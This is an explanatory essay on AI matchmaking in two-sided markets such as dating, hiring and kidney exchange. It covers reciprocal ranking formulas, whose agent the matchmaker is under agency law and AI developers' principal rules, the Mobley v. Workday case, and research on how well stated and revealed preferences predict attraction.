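# Whose preferences should an AI matchmaker serve when both sides are users?

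## How AI matchmakers work and who their users are

An AI matchmaker is software that recommends people to one another, ranks them or assigns them in pairs. Dating apps, job sites, some rental platforms and the programmes that arrange kidney swaps between strangers use such software. In most of these settings, the person who receives a recommendation and the person who appears in it are both users, and their wishes can conflict. Suppose a nurse most wants to work at a large hospital, which has one post and two hundred applicants, and its recruiters would rank her last if they read every application. If the matchmaker puts the hospital at the top of her list, she sees the job she wants most but probably spends an evening on a hopeless application, which also takes up the recruiters' time. If it leaves the hospital out because it predicts a rejection, she never learns of the vacancy, even though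 nobody at the hospital has rejected her.

### A market in which the recommended item can refuse

Economists call this a two-sided matching market. Each participant has preferences over the members of the other side and can take only a few partners, often just one. A match forms only if both accept. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley founded the modern theory in 1962, and Shapley shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics with Alvin Roth for work that grew out of it. In some of these markets, money reduces the conflict between the two sides' preferences. For example, an employer can raise the wage to win over a reluctant applicant. Money does much less in dating, and paying for a kidney is illegal almost everywhere.

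Recommending films is easier than recommending people. A film can't turn down a viewer, and a million people can stream it on the same night, so a film service only needs to predict how much each viewer will enjoy it and loses nothing by recommending the same film to everyone. Shop goods are a little closer to people because stock can run out, but the shop can order more, and goods don't choose their buyers. A hospital with one vacancy can hire only one nurse, and it can reject every applicant. If two hundred nurses see that hospital at the top of their lists, at least 199 won't get the job, even if each list accurately reflected what that nurse wanted. Computer scientists use the term "reciprocal recommendation" for recommending users to each other when a match needs the consent of both.

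The two sides of a match can come from two fixed groups, such as employers and applicants, or from the same group. On Grindr, a dating and social app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, any user can in principle pair with any other, so the two sides are the two people in each possible pair.

### From profile to match

Most matchmakers go through the same five steps: collect data, predict each side's interest, combine the predictions, show or assign partners, and observe what happens.

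AI matchmakers get their data from what users say and what they do. FirstDate, a dating pilot that Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) runs for public officers, relies on what users say. It opens with a questionnaire of more than thirty questions, according to Kai (2026), in *How Singapore’s government-run dating service works*. Such forms lose detail. A 30-year-old teacher who signed up told Ang (2026), in *Govt staff dating pilot*, that the question on dealbreakers offered only religion, smoking and diet. He would happily date someone of another religion but would not convert, and the form had no option for that. Commercial apps rely more on behaviour. Most show one profile after another and infer what each user likes from their swipes, the psychologist Jean Liu told Ang.

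A model uses these data to make two estimates for every candidate pair. For a nurse *n* and an employer *e*, p(n→e) is the estimated chance that the nurse would accept the employer, and p(e→n) is the estimated chance that the employer would accept the nurse. The two can differ widely. Suppose the nurse's estimates are 0.9 and 0.02 for the big hospital, and 0.5 and 0.4 for a small clinic across town.

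The third step turns each pair of numbers into one score. If the two decisions are independent, given what the model already takes into account, the chance of a match is the product:

p(match) = p(n→e) × p(e→n)

That gives 0.018 for the hospital and 0.20 for the clinic. A system that ranks by the nurse's interest alone puts the hospital first, while one that ranks by the product puts the clinic first because that match is about eleven times as likely. Neither order is simply correct. The product measures how likely a match is, not how much it would be worth to her, and if applying takes two minutes, she may sensibly prefer to try the hospital despite the low odds. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding whose wishes count and how much.

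The system may then use the scores to order a list, send one introduction a week or assign all the pairs at once. The choice affects who gets seen, because users have limited attention and look at people near the top of a list but seldom reach the fourth page.

The last step, feeding the outcome back into the model as training data, is the weakest. The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the matchmaker, can easily count clicks and replies, but the things users came for happen elsewhere and much later. The Aphrodite Project, a matching service that students in Singapore started in 2019, has paired more than 107,000 people. By the project's own figures, as Ang relays them, about two in five met their match in person, and the organisers have recorded 14 engagements and marriages. The true number is probably higher, since couples have no particular reason to report back, but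 14 is far too few to train a model on. The operator also gets no outcome data on pairs the system never shows, so if the hospital's recruiters never see the nurse, it cannot find out that the 0.02 was wrong.

### Ranking, assigning and interviewing

Matchmakers come in three main forms. One is a ranking engine, which gives each user an ordered list to choose from. It can update the lists every minute and handle users who join or leave at any time. But it usually builds each list separately, so the same popular person can top a thousand lists unless the operator adds a limit.

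A central assignment procedure gathers everyone's preferences by a deadline and computes all the matches together, so it can avoid assigning two doctors to a hospital with one post. FirstDate uses the best-known procedure of this kind, deferred acceptance, in which one side proposes and the other provisionally holds its best offer. Medical residencies and school places are older uses. The procedure needs a ranking from every participant, which FirstDate derives from its questionnaire. If those rankings misrepresent people's preferences, the matches will be poor even if the procedure runs correctly. Kenneth Tan, another psychologist whom Ang interviewed, pointed out that it is hard to judge how good the matching will be without knowing how the answers become rankings.

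The newest form is the conversational matchmaker, in which a language model interviews the user and the system later proposes a partner and gives reasons. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) follows Marie Lansley, a San Francisco resident who spent about 15 minutes talking to the voice on an app called Known about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later she got one match, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other and a US$15 charge to meet. He was not her type and she did not want to pay. *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) reports that the interviews ran to 30 minutes by October.

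A conversational interface changes the first and fourth steps of the pipeline. The system must still estimate interest on both sides and choose the pair, but the user sees even less of that than on an app with a visible list. It also gives written reasons for a match, which a ranked list does not, and a fluent paragraph about why a stranger suits you may change what you want.

### Four markets and who pays in each

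Dating is the most symmetrical case, since both people browse, both appear on other people's screens and both can decline. Payment is much less even. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) reports that subscribers make up less than 10% of Grindr's users but bring in more than 80% of its revenue. A free user is therefore both a customer and part of what subscribers pay to reach. Many daters now use AI of their own. In a Match Group survey of 3,000 British singles, 39% of daters, and 66% of those in Generation Z, had used AI in their dating lives. Pearl (2026), in *More Evidence Emerges That Dating Is Becoming a Bleak, AI-Powered Office Job*, also reports that one man suspected his assistant and his match's, both copies of Claude, had been chatting to each other.

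In hiring, the sides are applicants and employers, often with a recruiter in between. Employers usually pay per advertisement or by subscription, while applicants mostly search for free. An employer may fill fifty posts but an applicant normally takes one job, so a mistake that barely changes the employer's figures can waste months of an applicant's time.

In housing, the two sides are renters and landlords or their letting agents. Landlords commonly pay for listings and agents, and in some places renters pay application or screening fees even if they are rejected. In social housing, a public body or housing association allocates homes under priority rules, largely with public money, and the landlord's "preferences" are a policy about need.

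Kidney exchange only partly fits the two-sided picture. Its users form a single pool of patient-donor pairs, each of which gives a kidney and receives one, rather than two groups choosing each other. In each pair, the donor, perhaps a spouse, is willing to give a kidney, but the patient's body would reject it. The programme looks for another pair with the same problem, so that each donor can give to the other's patient. Longer loops are possible, and so are chains that begin with a donor who has no patient in mind. Medical compatibility mostly determines the matches, as taste does in dating, though patients and their surgeons can still turn down an offer. Health insurers or public health services generally pay for the operations.

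### Products in late 2026

Grindr launched its Edge tier worldwide on 17 November 2026 at $120 a month, alongside a free service and paid tiers at $22.99 and $44.99, according to Out's *Grindr says its $120 monthly AI plan will help you spend less* (2026). Edge is mainly a ranking engine. In *Testing EDGE, our first full-powered gAI™ subscription*, Balance (2026) describes daily profile recommendations, a recap of promising chats and missed connections, and "Profile Insights" about whom the subscriber is likely to get on with. Those insights include how likely the other person is to respond, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. Grindr therefore sells subscribers the second half of the prediction step, the estimate of the other person's interest. Users can switch the AI features off, and Grindr keeps sensitive health data out of them. Balance does not say whether switching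 them off also removes a user from the recommendations and insights that other people buy.

Justin McLeod, who founded the dating app Hinge in 2011, left as its chief executive at the end of 2025 to build Overtone (Fortune, 2025). In a post quoted in SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026), McLeod wrote that Overtone would offer introductions through voice and audio, with no swiping and no "juggling likes, matches and chats across many people at once." If McLeod keeps that promise, Overtone will limit how many people a user deals with at once, which most dating apps don't do. As of August 2026, Overtone planned to open in selected places later that year. McLeod had raised $18 million, some of it from Hinge's owner, Match Group, but had published little about how the service would choose its pairs.

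GovTech started FirstDate as a small pilot. It emailed public officers on 29 September 2026 and limited the pilot to unmarried officers aged 21 to 35, with no matches inside the same agency. *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers* (Ang, 2026) reports that each participant gets one match per cycle, with compatibility scores, and that both people must consent. Sign-ups for a further cycle were due to open on 20 October, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026). GovTech had not decided whether to go beyond the pilot. Tan thought the absence of a profit motive made FirstDate more trustworthy. That is partly right, but a government can have its own aims for its citizens' love lives, and press coverage quickly linked the scheme to Singapore's low birth rate. GovTech described a narrower aim, which was to find out whether offering fewer matches at a time would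 lead people to consider each one more carefully.

California's Skills Matching tool, which Governor Gavin Newsom announced on 19 October 2026, helps people who want to work for the state. They upload a resume, and generative AI suggests job classifications that suit their skills. Nearly 8,000 people had submitted resumes or other information to the prototype, according to MyNewsLA's *CalCareers Develops AI for Job Seekers* (2026). The tool does not make reciprocal recommendations, because it matches people to categories of job rather than to employers who could reject them. Rejections come later, when a department with a vacancy reads the application. The state built the tool and pays for it, and is also the employer on the other side. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, introduced in 2024, starts with the employer. A recruiter describes a role, and the AI agent searches for candidates and drafts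 messages to them. Those candidates are also LinkedIn users, but they did not set the search and do not see where they ranked in it.

### Whose wishes may compete

The nurse wants a job at the hospital, or at least a fair look at it. The hospital's recruiters want a short list of strong applicants. On most job sites the employer also pays for the service, so the site's sales team worries about whether it will renew. On dating apps, only a minority of users may pay. In the California case, taxpayers do. The operator wants revenue, growth or, if it is a public body, to meet a policy goal. The matches also affect people who never use the app. The hospital's patients will be treated by whichever nurse the matching sends, and the clinic across town may close a ward if nobody sees its vacancy.

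## Whom the matchmaker acts for

The nurse and the hospital's recruiters want different things from the same list, so it matters whose agent the matchmaker is. In law, an agent acts for another person, called the principal. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) applies this idea to hiring software using the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US common law that judges often follow. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship has four elements: the principal shows that they want the agent to act for them, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has a right to control the agent, and the agent agrees or simply does the work.

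An agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty, or duty of loyalty. Within the job, the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own, must not work for an opponent without permission, and must not use the principal's secrets against them. Software can't owe anyone a legal duty, so if a matchmaker acts as somebody's agent, these duties fall on the operator.

### Users, customers and principals

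A user deals with the system, a customer pays for it, and a principal is the person it acts for. Someone who hires a human matchmaker to find them a spouse is all three, but different people can easily hold these roles. A mother who buys her son a dating subscription is a customer, though the app should be acting for him. A job applicant who creates an account on an employer's recruitment page is a user, but she doesn't pay, and the software doesn't take instructions from her about whom to shortlist.

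A matchmaker can act for one side only, as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant does for recruiters. It can also be a neutral intermediary, like a mediator, that must treat both sides fairly but owes loyalty to neither. FirstDate's central assignment procedure is close to this. Or each user can have a delegate, an AI agent that acts for that user alone and deals with other users' delegates.

Much depends on who runs the delegates, even if giving each side its own seems the cleanest answer. The California Supreme Court considered a similar problem with human agents in *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker* (2016). The buyer and the seller of a house each had their own agent, but both agents worked for the same brokerage. The court held that the seller's agent owed the buyer the same duty as the brokerage did, including a duty to find out and disclose facts that affected the value of the house. By analogy, an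 operator that runs one delegate for the nurse and another for the hospital may still be a single agent acting for both sides.

### Dual agency and the "lawyer for the situation"

Real estate agents in the United States call this dual agency. One brokerage represents both the buyer and the seller of a home, who both want a sale but disagree about the price. States that allow it generally require informed consent from both, and that consent changes what the agent may do. In California, a dual agent must tell both clients about defects in the house, but needs the seller's permission to tell the buyer that the seller would take less than the asking price, and the buyer's permission to tell the seller that the buyer would pay more. The agent may therefore have to withhold the fact that would help a client most in the negotiation.

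Colorado and Florida forbid dual agency, but they let a "transaction broker" help both parties without owing either full loyalty. One reason for the ban is that a brokerage representing both parties can keep the whole commission, which gives it a motive to steer its buyers towards its own listings. Another is that many people sign the consent form without realising that they are giving up advice on price.

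It is harder for a reciprocal recommender to keep one side's information from the other than it is for an estate agent. When it puts the clinic above the hospital on the nurse's list, it uses what it has learned about the hospital's preferences to guide her. She may be grateful, and the hospital may not mind. But suppose she tells a conversational matchmaker that she would accept $2 an hour less than the advertised wage, and the clinic's manager talks to the same system that afternoon. A human agent who knew her figure would have to act as if they didn't. An operator can protect it better by storing it where the part of the system that talks to employers can't read it. Rankings are harder to keep confidential, because a nurse who sees the hospital drop to fortieth place can guess why.

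Lawyers have argued about the same arrangement for more than a century. In 1907 James Lennox, whose family's leather business could not pay its debts, consulted the Boston lawyer Louis Brandeis, who arranged for a partner in his firm to take charge of the assets for the creditors' benefit. The plan broke down, the business went into bankruptcy, and Lennox learned that Brandeis did not consider himself Lennox's lawyer. When asked whom he had represented, Brandeis reportedly answered that he was "counsel for the situation". Opponents used the episode against him in 1916, when President Wilson nominated him to the Supreme Court, but the Senate confirmed him.

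The legal scholar Geoffrey Hazard later defended the role in *Ethics in the Practice of Law* (1978). He pointed out that lawyers often act this way for business partners or members of a family, and that a trusted go-between can spare them the cost and hostility of each hiring a lawyer. John P. Frank, who reviewed Brandeis's record in 1965 and largely admired it, still advised fellow lawyers never to be counsel for a situation. A situation can't give instructions or sack its lawyer, so the lawyer ends up deciding what would be good for it. An operator that optimises "the health of the marketplace" is in much the same position.

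The American Bar Association's 1983 model rules let a lawyer act as an intermediary between clients who had given informed consent, but the lawyer had to withdraw if either client asked, and could not then represent either of them in the matter. The association deleted that rule in 2002 and left the subject to its general rule on conflicts of interest. Under its current guidance, a lawyer with two clients in one matter should normally expect to share relevant information between them, whereas the estate agent stays silent about price. Either practice can work if people know which one applies before they start talking. The transaction broker is probably the better model for most two-sided matchmakers, because it involves promising users less, and an operator could keep those promises.

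### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on whom a hiring system acts for was brought by an applicant who was only a user of the system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a maker of human-resources software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday responded that it was a software vendor and the discrimination statutes did not cover it.

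Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), starts from the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of an employer. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job, rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance. If so, Workday could be liable as their agent. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker takes no part in that decision, and neither does the email provider that carries the rejections. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. If vendors could not be liable as agents,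 it seemed that nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and Workday had not gone looking for workers. A job site that acts as a matchmaker finds vacancies for applicants and looks for workers for employers, so the employment-agency provisions may fit it better than they fitted Workday.

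The agency theory is weakest on control, because an employer can't see how Workday's models score applicants, let alone direct them applicant by applicant. Chang replies that the law requires only a right to control, even if the principal seldom uses it, and that employers keep that right because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. If recruiters read the recommendations before deciding, Chang would look at how often they overrule them. A recommendation that recruiters almost never overrule has the same weight as an automatic rejection. This seems a sensible test, and an operator could apply it using its logs.

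Chang also cites a California regulation of October 2025, under which anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated decision system, counts as an agent. The regulators finalised their wording after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers already had the order when they wrote the current complaint, so Chang is too generous in counting their agreement with Lin as convergence by three independent drafters.

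In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people join by opting in. It covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that employers differ and that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) notes that one Workday tool grades how well an applicant's skills fit the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She found that the applicants had enough in common because they had all allegedly competed under the same system. The standard at that stage is low, and the order's only immediate effect was to let other applicants receive notice of the suit.

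The case grew in June 2026, when Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at job qualifications. On 10 November it opposed the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed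 features and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people join such a suit after employers have rejected them, so their records would show many rejections with or without the AI. But it does weaken the inference that a long run of rejections means the algorithm is biased, and that inference was a major reason Mobley's complaint passed its first test. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

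Even if the agency theory holds, Mobley would not be one of Workday's principals. Workday would still act for the employers, who may use it to find the applicants they want, but it would also owe applicants a duty not to discriminate. A matchmaker can therefore have obligations to people whose instructions it does not have to follow.

### AI developers' rules on principals and third parties

AI developers have written a similar distinction into the documents they use to shape their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for those whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude (called operators) and the users of those products. Claude should also weigh the interests of other people, such as third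 parties in a conversation, but it need not take their instructions. In a negotiation, one of the constitution's examples, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

The firmest protection for non-principals is honesty. Claude should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may keep its opinions to itself. A Claude recruiting for the hospital could decline to tell the nurse the most the hospital would pay, but it could not tell her that the advertised wage was the limit if it knew otherwise.

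OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A message from anyone else, such as an email the model opens during a task, is information for the model to consider and carries no authority. Outsiders' interests still count, because one of the goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent serious harm to "users or others". OpenAI revises the document every few months, and this wording comes from the October 2025 version.

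Both documents work fairly well for an agent of one side, but they help much less when two users give the same matchmaker incompatible instructions. Suppose the nurse asks to appear near the top of every hospital's list, and the hospital asks to see only nurses with intensive-care experience, which she lacks. Both are principals in Anthropic's sense, and as users they have the same rank in OpenAI's chain of command. Anthropic lets the operator, the business that runs the product, tell Claude how to prioritise different users and what each may decide. In OpenAI's scheme, the developer's instructions rank above the users'. In practice, both companies leave the choice to the operator, within limits.

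A conversational matchmaker complicates this because each user is also a third party in other users' conversations. When Marie Lansley talked to the voice on Known, she was the user, and the man it later proposed as a match was a third party. In his interview, their roles were reversed. A rule that protects only the user who is present would therefore leave every user unprotected in everyone else's interview. Before the first conversation starts, the operator needs to set what may pass from one conversation to another.

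### The argument that the paying side should come first

Many operators would settle these conflicts by following the money. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. When the two sides want incompatible things, the matchmaker has to favour one of them.
2. An operator owes its best efforts to the people it has promised them to, and people secure that promise by paying.
3. Only one side has paid.
4. The other side gets a free service and can leave, so it loses nothing it was entitled to.

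It follows that the matchmaker should favour the side that pays.

In hiring, the conclusion is partly right. A hospital that buys a tool to rank applicants by its own lawful criteria should get that ranking, and a vendor that secretly reordered the list to help applicants would be cheating its customer. But the tool acts for the hospital because the hospital has delegated its own decision to it, not because the hospital paid. If a state government gave hospitals the same tool for free, it would still act for them.

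An agent's pay also often comes from someone other than the principal. When an insurer pays a lawyer to defend a driver in court, the driver is still the client, and professional rules forbid the insurer to interfere with the lawyer's independent judgement. American home sellers have long funded the commission of the buyer's agent, who still owes loyalty to the buyer. The federal definition of an employment agency, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted it in Mobley's case, covers anyone who regularly finds workers for employers "with or without compensation".

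The claim that the free side can leave is weak in hiring. Mobley clicked on job advertisements elsewhere and was taken to Workday's platform, where he had to create an account to apply. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, so an applicant who refused to use it would give up a good part of the job market.

The case for serving the payer is stronger on dating apps, since people can leave more easily, but it applies to only a small share of pairs. Suppose that 10% of an app's users subscribe, a little above Grindr's share, and that pairs form at random. Then 81% of pairs consist of two free users and 1% of two subscribers. The rule "serve the payer" favors one person over the other only in the remaining 18%, where a subscriber meets a free user.

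Even there, the app has usually made free users a promise too. Dating apps tell everyone who joins that they will help them meet someone, and a person can rely on that without paying. It is fair to sell subscribers extra filters or an end to advertisements, because these take nothing from the other person. It is harder to justify selling a subscriber more of a free user's attention than that user would choose to give. The subscriber may not gain much from it either, because free users who get too many unwanted approaches stop replying, though the operator might still profit.

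### Whether a matchmaker can be neutral

The usual objection to an operator favouring neither side is that every way of breaking a tie favours somebody. Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ben, are looking for work, and a hospital and a clinic have one post each. Ana wants the hospital and Ben wants the clinic, but the hospital prefers Ben and the clinic prefers Ana. Everyone would accept their second choice. If the matchmaker goes by what the nurses want, both nurses get their first choice and both employers get their second. The only other way to fill both posts gives the employers their first choice and the nurses their second. Going by who registered first would regularly favour whichever side tends to sign up early, even though it looks impartial.

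A coin toss is more neutral because each side has an even chance beforehand and the operator can't tilt the result. One side will still get its way, so the objection is right about outcomes. But an operator can still use a neutral procedure, as a referee does, by fixing a rule in advance that gives neither side an advantage and then sticking to it.

Equal treatment is difficult to define because the matchmaker could give an equal say to each side or to each participant. Both methods are impartial in their own way, but they can give different answers. Suppose the matchmaker can show the hospital's vacancy to all 200 nurses or only to the ten whom the hospital is most likely to want. The other 190 nurses would rather see it, but the hospital would rather they didn't, and so would the ten, who would face less competition. If each side has an equal say, the hospital's preference counts as much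 as whatever the nurses collectively want. If each participant has an equal say, the 190 outvote the hospital and the ten.

Neutrality is easier to check in a dating service with a single pool, because any two users can swap places. An operator can exchange their positions, keep their preferences and profiles the same, and check whether a rule still treats them the same. A rule that multiplies the two people's estimated interest passes this test, because the product is the same in either order, but one that adds points for a subscription fails. Nurses and hospitals can't swap places as easily, because they have different things at stake. An operator matching them would do better to state which side its rule favours, and by how much, than to call the service neutral.

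## What counts as a user's preference

Whichever side a matchmaker acts for, it has to find out what those people want, and the evidence can conflict. Suppose Maya tells a dating app that she wants a long-term partner who lives nearby and would like children. Daniel fits that description best, but she mostly opens the profiles of the best-looking men, especially Leo's. The app's model predicts that she is most likely to reply to Sam, who writes short, funny openers and is online when she is. A year later she is happiest with Omar, whom she met at a friend's dinner and would have swiped past on the app.

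Daniel matches Maya's stated preference, which is what she says she wants when asked. Leo matches her revealed preference, which an observer infers from her choices. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this idea in 1938. Under his rule, a person who picks one option when another is available prefers the one they picked. Sam matches her predicted preference, which is a model's estimate of how she would respond to someone. A model trained on replies predicts replies, whether or not they lead to a relationship. Omar matches her reflective preference, which is what she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and had tried it or thought it over calmly.

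Reflective preference is the hardest of these to determine, because experience changes people. If Maya had spent the year with Daniel, she might now say just as sincerely that he was the right choice.

### Whether questionnaires predict attraction

Many matchmakers start from stated preferences, so it matters how well these predict whom people like. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel asked two groups of students (163 and 187) to fill in a half-hour questionnaire with more than 100 measures of personality, values and ideals. A week or two later, each student had four-minute speed dates with about twelve others and rated their desire for each. The researchers predicted these ratings using random forests, a machine-learning method that can pick up complicated combinations of answers.

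They split desire into three parts: how much a person tends to like everyone, how much everyone tends to like that person, and how much one person especially likes another. The questionnaires predicted 4–18% of the variation in general liking and 7–27% in general popularity, but essentially none in one person's special liking for another, which was the largest part. The students' impressions straight after each date, above all their sense of chemistry, predicted 16–29% of this special liking, so it wasn't pure noise.

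A dating service that had only these questionnaires could therefore guess who will be popular but not who will suit Maya in particular. But the students were close in age and had four minutes together, and Joel and colleagues accept that age or religion might predict more in a mixed population. They also didn't test long-term compatibility or the swiping data that commercial apps use.

A much larger study measured how well people's ideals predict their feelings about someone they already know. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable each of 35 traits would be in an ideal partner. They then rated a real person on the same traits, either their current partner or, if they were single, the person they most wanted to be with.

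People had stronger romantic feelings for someone who fitted their ideal more closely, with a standardised effect of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect association. But almost everyone wants a loyal, funny partner and likes people with those traits. Removing these shared tastes reduced the effect to 0.19, and a stricter adjustment reduced it to 0.11. The effect was much weaker for single traits. People who say humour matters a great deal give it only slightly more weight than people who say it doesn't. This difference was largest for religion, which supports asking users about it.

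Participants also misjudged which traits attracted them. "A good lover" ranked twelfth when they rated their ideals but first in how closely it correlated with their actual feelings, while "patient" and "a good listener" ranked much lower on the second measure than on the first. Some of the correlation may come from feelings influencing the ratings, since people in love probably rate their partners generously.

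The case that matters most to a dating app, a single person considering someone new, remains unsettled. Singles in the worldwide survey showed an effect of 0.19. In a separate American sample, Eastwick and colleagues recorded people's ideals about three and a half months before asking about a particular person. The effect was 0.01 among the 687 who were still single and 0.24 among the 189 who had found a partner in between. One possible reason singles showed a larger effect in the worldwide survey is that it took place in one sitting, so some may have described an ideal with a particular person in mind.

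The two projects' findings are more compatible than their headlines suggest. The effects of single traits were so small that detecting a typical one would take about 4,500 participants, far more than attended the speed dates. Stated preferences give some information about whom a person will like, but not enough for a service to promise a tailored match from a form.

Language models might do better, because an interview can record things that a form leaves out, but recent evidence does not show whether they do. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie et al., 2026) used language models to play the men and women in a simulated Chinese marriage market, and checked their simulated preferences against a statistical model of Chinese mate preferences. This shows that a language model can imitate average tastes, but not that it can predict which two strangers will get on. A proper test would be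 to interview real people, record the model's predictions before they meet, and see whether they are more accurate than guesses based on each person's general popularity. Services such as Known, which already interview users and then introduce them, could run this test.

### OkCupid's false match scores

Predictions can also change the behaviour they are meant to predict. The dating site OkCupid gave each pair of users a match percentage, based on their answers to questions, the answers they wanted from a partner and how much each question mattered to them. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), the site's co-founder described an experiment in which it told some pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%.

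*OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016) reports that when users saw the true score, the chance that one sent a first message was 14.2%, and the chance that a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages was about 10%. When users saw a false score of 90%, these chances rose to 16.9% and 17%. The false score had little effect on whether people wrote but a large effect on whether they kept talking.

OkCupid then tried the reverse. It took pairs with true compatibility scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed them a random score that was wrong two-thirds of the time, according to Pacific Standard's *Can You Make Two People Like Each Other Just By Telling Them*. Conversations went best when the score was both high and true. But if a pair could have only one of the two, Rudder wrote, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

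The experiment shows that an operator can't validate a visible score by counting conversations, since showing the score causes some of them. Rudder also took it as evidence that the suggestion made people like each other, but people can exchange four messages without liking each other. One user commented under the post that she had spent two hours at a time with matches above 90% who bored her, hoping things would improve because the number was so high.

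In *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder), the journalist Todd Zwillich raised the complaint that users might have missed a good match because the site told them it was a bad one. Rudder answered that everyone who sent a message while shown a test score learned about it afterwards. This doesn't help the users with the strongest complaint, who saw a falsely low score and never sent a message.

### When engagement misleads a well-meaning operator

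If people can't say what they want, a platform can watch what they do instead, but their behaviour can mislead it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models how this can happen with social media feeds, and the model also applies to swiping. Each user has an impulsive side, which wants whatever is tempting now, and a deliberate side, which weighs the session against other uses of the time. The platform wants users to be happy but can observe only how much they use it.

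A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the first profile of the evening is worth 6 points to Maya's deliberate side, because it might be someone new, and each further profile subtracts 1 point for lost sleep. After each profile, she impulsively views another with probability p, so she views 1/(1 − p) profiles on average.

| p | Profiles viewed | Value to Maya |
|---|---|---|
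| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −3 |

As the app becomes more tempting, its usage figures rise fivefold while Maya benefits less and less. In the last row she would be better off deleting it, and she will if her deliberate side notices. Until then, the app looks successful to the operator. But Maya may also stay longer because the profiles suit her better, and the operator can't distinguish the two cases from engagement alone.

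In hiring, recruiters' past decisions are the equivalent of clicks. A hospital may say it wants nurses who will care well for patients and stay, but its recruiters, with two hundred applications to read, may pick candidates from the nursing schools they know. A model trained on those decisions predicts whom the recruiters would pick, and it can do so very accurately without identifying better nurses. A year later, the ward manager may wish the hospital had hired someone else.

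Training on job performance instead would bring the model closer to what the hospital would endorse, but the hospital has performance records only for people it hired. Suppose it hires nurses with weak grades only if their references are superb. Those nurses may do as well as the rest of its staff, so a model trained on staff records could wrongly give grades no weight when assessing all applicants.

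### Wanting someone who may say no

Samuelson's rule requires that both options really were available. A shopper who takes the apple could have had the pear. A nurse can't choose the hospital, only apply to it, and whether she applies depends on her chances as well as her wishes. Roughly, she applies if

p(e→n) × v > c

where p(e→n) is the chance that the employer accepts her, v is what the job is worth to her and c is the cost of applying. Say the hospital job is worth 100 to her, the clinic job 30, and an application costs 5. With a 0.02 chance at the hospital, applying there is worth 2, so she doesn't bother. With a 0.4 chance at the clinic, applying is worth 12, so she does. Her clicks suggest that she prefers the clinic, though she values the hospital job more than three times as much.

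An operator that treats those clicks as her level of interest and then multiplies by the hospital's chance of accepting her counts the risk of rejection twice. The error can also persist after her chances improve. If the hospital opens ten more posts and her chance rises to 0.3, applying becomes worth 30 to her, but the model still rates her as uninterested and may not show her the vacancy.

The remedy is to estimate desire and acceptance separately, as Fan and colleagues do in their simulation. Each simulated person first scores how much they would like a candidate, and only then considers how likely the candidate is to accept, which they learn from earlier replies. A candidate they don't want never becomes attractive just for being likely to accept. This method reached an average welfare score of 56.01, against 54.87 for deferred acceptance. But a version that ignored the chance of acceptance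 scored 55.92, so learning who would accept contributed very little to the gain.

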